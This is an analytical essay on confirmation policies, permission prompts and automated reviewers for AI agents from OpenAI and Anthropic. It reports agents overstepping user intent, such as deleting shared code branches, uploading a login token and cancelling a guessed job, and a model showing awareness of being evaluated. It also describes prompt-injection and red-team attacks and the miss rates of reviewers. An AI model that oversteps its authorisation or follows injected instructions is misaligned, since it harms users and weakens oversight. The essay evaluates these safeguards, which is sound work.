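The general score barely moved in eighteen months, although the models became far more capable. OpenAI may have changed the tests during that time, so differences of a point or two between rows mean little. A higher score might also have required more interruptions than users would tolerate. The GPT-5.6 card reports that in coding work the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though the rates were low, so a model can apparently become more inclined to overstep without a change in its confirmation score.

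A per-action score also makes the agent look more reliable than it is over a whole errand. Suppose on the Lisbon trip the agent has a 93% chance of asking before it enters the passport details, the same chance before it emails the team, and a 98% chance before each of the two payments. If misses are independent, it asks before all four actions in 0.93² × 0.98² of trips, or 83%. In about one trip in six, it takes at least one of these actions without asking. Most of those misses would do no harm because the action was right anyway, but the user can't tell in advance on which trips the agent will fail to ask.

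### What a confirmation score leaves out

An agent that asked before every click would have perfect recall, but it would be too tedious to use. On the Lisbon trip, it would ask at least twelve questions, eight of them about steps like opening a conference website. Judging a confirmation system therefore also requires its false alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable actions at which the agent stopped to ask.

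OpenAI did report how often other safeguards were triggered needlessly. Operator had a separate monitor that looked for prompt injection on the screen and paused the agent if it found any. The monitor caught 99% of 77 attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, about one in 300. The 55% figure for harmless requests is the equivalent measure for refusals. For confirmations, the three cards give only recall, so they don't report how often the agents asked needlessly. Needless questions cause approval fatigue, which makes users more likely to approve an important action without checking it.

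Recall also depends on which actions OpenAI chose to count, and these probably don't include choices like sorting flights by price.

Confirmations also depend on the user catching the mistake. OpenAI estimated that they reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%, but didn't explain how it arrived at the number. Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, so the estimate seems to assume that users notice nearly every mistake the agent shows them. If they noticed only half, the reduction would be about 46%. In the medication reminder example, a question such as "Shall I save this reminder?" helps only if the user compares the date with the prescription, and people in the plan-then-execute experiment often trusted plans they could have checked.

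The wording of the question also matters, because the model writes it. OpenAI illustrates its defences against prompt injection with an example in which a user asks Operator to check their email and one message contains a link to a survey. Without opening the link, Operator tells the user there is an email "from you", with a survey "that you requested me to complete", and asks whether to go ahead. OpenAI presents this as a success, and nothing does happen without approval. But the question repeats the planted message's account, and a busy user could easily mistake it for a reminder of something they had set up earlier. OpenAI describes confirmations, watch mode and refusals as "speed bumps for potential attackers", which seems about right.

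### From trained habit to written policy

Even the first model, the one behind Operator, took instructions about when to ask. In a prompt for one benchmark, OpenAI wrote, "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." The instruction was reasonable because a benchmark has no user to answer, but it also shows that OpenAI expected a few words in a prompt to be enough to stop the model from asking. When OpenAI opened the model to outside developers in March 2025, it warned that their ability to change the standing instructions made it easier to get the model to break its rules, and it had testers look for missed confirmations.

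By GPT-5.6, OpenAI was training its model to follow a platform-level policy for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that developers can supply and configure. Both policies can be changed without retraining the model. A developer building a travel agent could, for instance, let it reserve hotels with free cancellation without asking but require it to ask before booking any non-refundable fare. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it change the platform policy quickly if a problem comes to light and lets developers adapt the confirmation rules to their product.

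Users may have less say over when an agent asks before acting than it appears, because OpenAI trains its models to rank the platform's rules above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. When two products built on the same model ask different questions, it is because two companies made different decisions for the user. A user can tell an AI travel agent to ask more often, and it will probably comply, but the policy may not allow it to ask less often.

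A model has to interpret a written policy, so the policy can't block an action the way a card limit can. If the model doesn't recognise that a button marked "Continue" will charge the card, a rule about purchases won't prevent the charge.

### Rules and judgement in the workplace tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the most useful evidence on what such a policy achieves, because OpenAI ran the same tests with and without it. The agents worked in realistic applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. This time OpenAI counted unwanted outcomes instead of missed questions. The table shows the share of runs with each outcome for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026). Users get the version with the policy by default.

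| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
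| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Disrupted service | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumvented restriction | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenAI designed these tasks to go wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar files and accounts, and complicated permissions, although every task could be completed safely. The one-in-five rate of bad outcomes for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore doesn't measure how often ordinary office errands end badly. The comparisons between columns are more informative than the rates themselves.

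The written policy more than halved unwanted outcomes for GPT-5.6 Sol and removed four-fifths of unauthorised transactions. It had much less effect on Astra. Astra's overall rate of unwanted outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and without sample sizes it's hard to say whether that difference is real. Astra without a policy still did better overall than Sol with one. On this evidence, using a better-trained model helps the user more than giving a weaker model a written policy.

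Purchases are an exception. OpenAI also tested Terra and Luna, the two cheaper models in the GPT-5.6 family. With the policy, Terra made unauthorised transactions in 4.6% of runs and Luna in 5.3%. Both rates are lower than Astra's without the policy (6.8%), and Terra's is close to Astra's with it (4.3%). A purchase is fairly easy to recognise, so even a weaker model can mostly follow a rule to ask before paying. Leaks of private data are harder to write a rule for. An agent may have permission to send an email and still attach the wrong one of two similar files, and no simple trigger distinguishes that mistake from attaching the right file. The policy reduced Sol's leaks by little more than a third and made no visible difference to Astra's.

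OpenAI trained Astra both to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, so Astra may have absorbed much of the policy and apply it when nobody supplies the text. It is therefore too simple to attribute Astra's improvement to judgement and Sol's to rules. The results don't show whether Astra understands why a user would object to a payment or has just learned to stop at payments.

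Some evidence also suggests that training doesn't fully replace instructions. OpenAI used to give its models extra instructions to avoid overwriting a user's changes to files. For GPT-5.6, it dropped them and relied on training because it wanted the model to work more independently. Sol avoided overwriting changes in 83% of cases, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. Both models completed 44% of tasks correctly without overwriting changes. The models differ in other ways, so removing the instructions may not have caused the drop.

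There are two further reasons to doubt that the workplace results fully apply outside the test. First, OpenAI may have counted a run as safe once the agent stopped to ask, in which case the policy's measured benefit assumes that a real user would have said no. Second, Astra may behave better when it recognises a test. In a simulation based on OpenAI employees' coding tasks, its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.8% of runs, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in that simulation. This improvement is smaller than the fivefold gap between the two models in the workplace test without the policy. With the policy on, as users have it, the workplace gap is between two- and threefold, which is probably a better guide to what they would notice.

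### Dots: asking when the user is elsewhere

Operator and ChatGPT agent started work when the user typed a request, whereas a dot may start by itself. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and asks for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, 2026). Users can reach a dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), dots launched on GPT-6 Astra less than a day after OpenAI delayed the next version over safety concerns.

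When a dot has no task from the user, it searches the connected apps for ways to help. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's launch page as saying that this background research uses read-only tools. That limit holds even if the model fails to ask for approval. The launch page also describes an early tester whose dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved it.

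The user has to settle more when confirming the invoice than when confirming a purchase in Operator. Someone who asks Operator to buy shoes has already decided to buy them, and the confirmation concerns the details. The tester had to decide whether to send an invoice at all, whether the amount was right and whether it was going to the right person, without having followed the work. Watch mode would defeat the purpose of an agent designed to carry on while the user is away, so much more depends on the dot asking at the right moments and including enough information for the user to answer.

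OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots because they work longer and on their own initiative. The harness also gives that policy higher priority than the one in Codex. On a harder selection of the workplace tasks, OpenAI found severe misbehaviour in 0.84% of runs with dots, slightly less than with the same model in Codex. This measure is stricter about what counts as serious, so the figure can't be compared with the 3.0% in the table above. A later section covers OpenAI's tests in which permissions changed midway or one task followed another.

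The policy tells dots to stay away from other people's agents unless the user explicitly asks for contact. In a test with a message board full of bad instructions, Astra in its ordinary setup engaged with the board in 27% of runs, though it never followed the instructions. Dots never engaged with the board. The setups differed in more than the policy, but the result suggests that written rules remain useful for a strong model when the right action depends on the user's preferences. Good judgement may be enough for the model to reject a suspicious request, but the model still needs to be told whether its user minds it chatting with strangers' agents.

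Before the launch, OpenAI had red-teamers, testers who play the attacker, target dots in mock workplaces. They posed as colleagues, marketplace websites or other automated agents, and tried to extract private data and get outsiders added to internal meetings. Dots generally resisted instructions hidden in attachments and messages, and every attempt to send data from a company address to a private one failed. The testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and in when dots asked for confirmation. OpenAI rewrote parts of the policy and reports that the changes addressed the problems in the selected scenarios it retested. Some known vulnerabilities remained. Exploiting them typically took a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques, and the attacks were often hard to reproduce.

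Those retests included dots instructed never to ask permission and to work entirely by themselves. Here the policy conflicts most clearly with the user's wishes, since the user has made a choice about their own affairs and, on a simple view of user control, the dot should respect it. Overriding the instruction for a few risky actions probably still serves what the user would want, provided that OpenAI, which controls the list of those actions, keeps it short. A person who types "never ask me" is thinking about tedious questions, not about a stranger who writes next week posing as the finance department.

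Automated attacks on dots also failed. OpenAI sent them 50,000 simulated emails, including 16,600 attacks written by a model that had read the confirmation policy, and found no unauthorised action. When dots noticed something suspicious, they often held back the risky step and told or asked the user. The security company Gray Swan had more success against Astra itself, in tests that also covered coding and computer use. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Confirmation should therefore remain a second barrier for dots as well, in case the first one fails.

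OpenAI has since added a kind of confirmation that doesn't depend on the model. In November 2026 it released a payment feature through which dots can buy things without seeing the user's card details. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) states that every purchase requires a security check. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, selects a card and approves with something like a fingerprint or a face scan. The payment can't go through without the check, even if the model fails to recognise that it is making a purchase. The check applies only to payments made through Wallet. If a dot is signed in to a shop that has the user's card on file, protection presumably depends on the confirmation policy. Steele also reports that OpenAI eventually wants agents to have more control over purchases,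 so the check may not remain mandatory for every payment.

Logins have gone in the opposite direction, toward less user involvement. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots have been able to sign in to websites through a password manager since 2 December, the day OpenAI extended them from its most expensive personal plan to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus. Having to take over the browser to enter each password was a nuisance, but it let users know when the agent was about to enter their bank or email account. With a password manager, they may not notice. A new activity view lists the agent's background work and lets users stop or redirect it. This will help only those who open it, and the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents live.

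## What people do with permission prompts: the evidence from Claude Code

OpenAI relies largely on the model to recognise when it should ask the user. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, instead used permission prompts by default. The harness issues these prompts under fixed rules, regardless of how the model judges the action, so users get many questions about harmless steps.

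Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the old default, now called Manual mode. In this mode, Claude Code stops for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. The prompt shows the command, and the user can approve it, refuse it or turn off future prompts for commands of that kind. Users can also write allow rules, which approve a type of command in advance, or start a session in a mode that skips nearly all prompts.

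### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at how people's oversight of an agent changes as they get used to it. It uses two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. The first consists of whole Claude Code sessions, so the researchers could compare new users with experienced ones. The second consists of 998,481 individual tool calls, without the sessions around them, from other companies' agents built on Anthropic's models. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the material themselves, so a Claude model judged things like how complex a task was or whether a person was involved.

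Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as users moving, with experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of users watching closely than it seems. Users who have turned prompts off can no longer object by refusing one, so some of the extra interruptions may simply replace refusals. Experienced users may also attempt harder jobs, as Anthropic acknowledges.

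People also seem to interrupt mostly to get the work right. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing damage was not among the five reasons listed, although some corrections may have prevented it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and similarly found that 65% stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, while 34% did so when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

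Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for approval before an action in only 11%. Like OpenAI's confirmations, these questions depend on the model's judgement. The mode that has since replaced Manual as the default encourages Claude to ask fewer of them.

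Among tool calls from other companies' agents, about 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats those figures as upper bounds because the model that classified the calls sometimes misclassified them as having human involvement. Involvement was also lower on complex tasks, where it might matter more. 87% of calls on the simplest tasks had some, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of all the calls appeared irreversible.

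The 0.8% figure for irreversible calls comes from a sample in which nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where much can be undone. For the Lisbon trip, by contrast, two of the twelve calls were irreversible. If permission prompts had the same mix as the sample, someone who read every prompt would see an irreversible action about once in 125.

### Approved commands and rejected plans

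Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the approval rate for prompts at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show whether users are paying attention. If three in every hundred commands deserved refusal, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 97% of all commands. To measure attention, one has to know how many of the approved commands were bad.

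The plan figure is also less of a contrast than it seems. Rejecting a plan in Claude Code normally means choosing "No, keep planning" and saying what to change, so many of the 39% are probably requests for a revision. Users are also more likely to have opinions about plans than about individual commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and estimated that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who has left the choice of commands to the agent has little basis for refusing a particular one. Users have far more commands than plans to judge, too, since each of their messages led to about ten actions on average.

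Actively discussing a decision with an agent does not guarantee that the user decides independently. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked through a policy question with a coding agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. A user can argue over the details of a plan the agent wrote and still accept most of its assumptions.

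Users' settings are better evidence of how they feel about prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands, and hardly any of those rules were narrow. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

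The 97% counts only the prompts that still appeared under these settings, and the people who disliked prompts most had presumably removed many of theirs. Users who kept the prompts on approved nearly all of them, even though these users might be expected to take more care.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

To find out whether people would notice a bad command, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a dedicated test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

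The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%). They refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place. The reviewer blocked 937 of them (89%), and its block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. The reviewer and the testers therefore both stopped 137 commands and both missed 110. Because testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, adding them to the reviewer would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who just repeats an automated check, after a run of other prompts, seems to add very little.

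Late in a session, the danger of a command hardly seems to have affected whether testers in the experiment approved it. They refused 5% of the dangerous prompts, while users in everyday work refuse 3% of all prompts. The comparison is loose, because the testers weren't ordinary users and Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

We can put the catch rates into the compounding formula from the first section, assuming a run of 40 steps in which each step has a 2% chance of departing from what the user wanted.

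| Check before every step | Catch rate | Chance that at least one departure gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 55% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 54% |
| Testers on average | 13.6% | 50% |
| Testers early in a session | about 17% | 49% |
| Automated reviewer | 89% | 8% |

On these numbers, a user who approves all 40 steps by hand reduces the risk from 55% to 50%, a small benefit for 40 interruptions. A check is worthwhile only when it catches a good share of departures. Halving the risk would require catching about 60% of them.

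The bottom row is probably too optimistic for ordinary tasks, because a second model is less likely to spot a wrong date or the wrong mailing list than a command that destroys data.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

Anthropic published these results in the same article that announced the automated reviewer as the default, and it had commercial reasons to favour the reviewer. The reviewer lets Claude work for longer without stopping, and Anthropic reports that business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. Anthropic chose the commands and doesn't list them, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was to a working programmer. The reviewer's written rules are also designed to catch clearly dangerous commands, so the test favours it to some extent.

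In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a programmer who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepted the broad conclusion. He wrote that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that frequent requests to click "OK" clearly won't make people behave safely. But he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and he wanted independent confirmation of the article's separate claims about prompt injection.

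A more serious problem is that the testers had little reason to care. They weren't protecting their own code, and they might reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. Knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful, but probably not as careful as the owner of a live database. The rate for people guarding their own work is likely higher than 13.6%, perhaps much higher early in the day.

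Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were the same throughout. The decline looks more like fatigue, but it could also reflect who reached 50 prompts, since testers who clicked through quickly may have seen more of them. Anthropic doesn't mention whether the timing of the swap was random.

Some evidence comes from real sessions, in which people had their own work to lose. Anthropic took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different jobs, and flagged sessions aren't typical of all sessions.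 The comparison therefore can't show that the reviewer caused the difference, though manual approval did fail to prevent serious harm in some real sessions.

Anthropic's claim is narrower than the headline figures suggest. In March it wrote that the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and in August it still advised users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment is evidence about what typical users do with a stream of prompts, not about what a person can catch when they expect trouble and have time to look.

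### Why people stop reading

In an independent survey of 115 software practitioners, reported in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. 33.6% also said they had become less careful over time. One practitioner complained in an interview that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

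These answers are self-reported and probably generous. But 76.6% also said that they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges. If they do, that is the best reason to think the 13.6% figure is too low for real users.

The survey by Wu and colleagues is less reassuring. It found that 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, which was not significantly lower than the 67% among other developers.

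Someone who reviews the finished code carefully can still miss a bad command, because reading a password file or deleting a folder may leave no trace in that code.

Developers who knew of the risks didn't review actions more closely either. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and grow more casual. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than others did. The survey sample was not representative, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too fast. Even so, the survey offers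 little support for the idea that warning people about the dangers will make them read prompts.

Developers who inspected the line-by-line record of code changes, however, were less likely to approve four types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that this record gives people something concrete to check. Permission prompts often lack that detail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working on users' files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever is inside the script. Automatic approval contributed to 80 reports, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

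None of this is unique to AI. Both surveys draw on older research that found people pay less attention to a security warning the more often they see it, and that Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them. Research on automation also found that people monitor a machine less closely when they're busy with something else. A developer using Claude Code gets repeated, usually needless warnings about an automated process, often in the middle of other work, so one would expect inattention.

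The volume of work makes it harder still. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, recalls a principle that safety researchers developed in the 1980s, when computers began to control dangerous equipment: automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August agents at Anthropic itself were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week just to read everything their agents produced.

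### When people do refuse

People can do much better than Anthropic's testers under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the agent attempted, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

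Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. They were telling the two apart, although they spent only about eight seconds on each action. At that blocking rate, the chance of an unrequested action getting through during a 40-step run would be about 28%.

Several things made the task easier than approving shell commands. Each prompt described the action in plain language, with the amount, the recipient or the data involved. There were only 18 prompts, and participants should have refused more than a third of them, so they had good reason to stay alert. Real sessions have many more prompts and far fewer that matter. Approval also depended heavily on what the agent wanted to do. Almost 90% of these participants let it call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 35% let it read their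 bank transactions.

Cutting the number of prompts brought no visible improvement, and automated screening won't protect users who approve the actions it flags. In a second group, a model handled eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants in this group approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action.

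A third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, the lowest share of the three groups. Participants in all three groups said they felt highly in control.

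## Letting a second model approve: Claude Code's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review

People who approve an agent's actions one by one tend to approve the bad ones too. The companies behind the main coding agents have responded by having an automated reviewer make most of the approval decisions. Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, also calls its version Auto-review.

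Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for people who had already stopped using permission prompts. They could run Claude Code in a sandbox, which takes effort to maintain and gets in the way when the agent needs the network, or switch off permission checks altogether. Anthropic's incident log illustrates the risks. Claude had deleted branches (separate lines of work on a code project) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeagerness, meaning the model was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

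Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the reviewer might still allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous, and this has turned out to be the reviewer's main weakness.

### How auto mode handles an action

Many actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written, which can allow an action, block it or require the user's approval. It then allows most actions that only read or search, and most edits to files in the project folder, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. The reviewer checks most of the remaining actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to connected services and requests to start subagents.

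When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code also suspends the broad allow rules that nearly half of users had written. If those rules stayed active, the reviewer would never receive the commands that could do the most damage.

The reviewer checks an action in up to two stages. In the first, it is instructed to block when in doubt and gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. If the verdict is "allow", the action runs. If it is "block", the reviewer gets the same material again and reasons before making the final decision. This saves time and money because most actions pass the first stage.

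Anthropic gives the reviewer only the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It leaves out the agent's messages so that they can't sway the reviewer, for example by claiming that the user "implicitly approved" something earlier. It also leaves out tool results, such as web pages and files, because prompt injections come from them. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

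If the agent cancels a job called abc123 and the user never mentioned that name, a reviewer without this material can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. But in Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse at catching overreaching actions when it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overreaching actions but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few facts about the situation. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and tells the reviewer.

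When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach, and the user normally isn't interrupted. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, users can't change these limits, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

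### Serving a goal and having permission

The reviewer has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action helps with what the user wants. Anthropic instructs the reviewer to treat everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under those instructions, even a user who asks "can we fix this?" has not given permission to fix it.

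Two cases adapted from the incident log show the difference. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. This served the stated goal, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, and deleting the shared ones was irreversible.

In the other, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a computation running on a shared cluster. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorised cancelling one job, but the agent guessed which one, and the job it picked could have belonged to somebody else. Anthropic designed auto mode to block both actions.

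In practice, the rule matters only for actions that fall under one of the reviewer's block rules. In March there were more than twenty of these, covering things like mass deletion, sending data outside the organisation and weakening security, and the current list is considerably longer. Taken literally, the rule would make delegation impossible, since the point of using an agent is to let it make choices, such as which flight to book for a trip to Lisbon.

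Permission for such an action has to be specific. Anthropic gives the example of a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. Telling Claude "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block, because the user has to name what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch it will overwrite. The approval covers only one action unless the user says it is a standing approval.

The reviewer interprets restrictions more broadly. If the user says "don't push", it blocks every matching action until the user lifts the restriction, even if Claude judges that some condition has been met. This asymmetry seems right, because wrongly assuming permission can destroy someone's work, while an unnecessary block usually only means a retry. However, the reviewer rereads restrictions from the conversation each time, so compacting the conversation can remove them. Anthropic advises users who need a firm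 guarantee to write a deny rule, which the harness enforces.

### The first error rates

Anthropic's March description included error rates with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer. The false alarm rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions, a figure Anthropic calls "the honest number", and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

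The 17% figure is also the least certain. It amounts to about nine of the 52 actions, so even if the 52 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. But they came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where it was flagged afterwards, so overreach that nobody noticed is missing. Anthropic also used its set of overreaching actions to tune the fast check and choose what the reviewer receives, which tends to make results look better than they would on new cases.

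In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer accepted this as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

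By itself, the fast check missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, so roughly three-fifths of the final misses were actions that it had stopped and the slower check then allowed. This fits Anthropic's explanation, since a model that reasons at length about a conversation has more opportunity to find something in it that looks like permission.

The slower check is still worth having because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous.

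| | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, out of 9,990 | about 850 | about 40 |
| Dangerous calls blocked, out of 10 | about 9 | about 8 |

The slower check removes about 810 false alarms and lets through one more dangerous action. With both checks, two dangerous actions get through, or between one and three if the miss rate is between 9% and 30%. A person who stopped dangerous actions at the same 13.6% rate as Anthropic's paid testers would have stopped one or two of the ten, though the testers faced a different set of commands.

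Five of every six blocks in this example are false alarms. That is tolerable only because the agent usually tries again after a false alarm without notifying the user. If every false alarm stopped the work, a long task with 200 reviewed calls would have about a 55% chance of being interrupted by at least one.

### Later tests

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic collected more evidence in an experiment with paid testers, where the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It caught 83% in March, but the difference doesn't establish an improvement, because the March sample is too small and the newer commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous.

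Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. On a second set of attacks, which Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was shown. But the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would be likely to do unprompted, so the 7% is weak evidence of how often the reviewer would miss ordinary overreach.

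Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Auto-review. These results are misleading as a comparison of reviewers, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks switched off, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Without a reviewer, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, and Auto-review prevented more than two-thirds of those. The test is better evidence that Claude resists injected instructions than that auto mode catches them. It also left out the protections in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI had released a newer Auto-review by the time Anthropic published.

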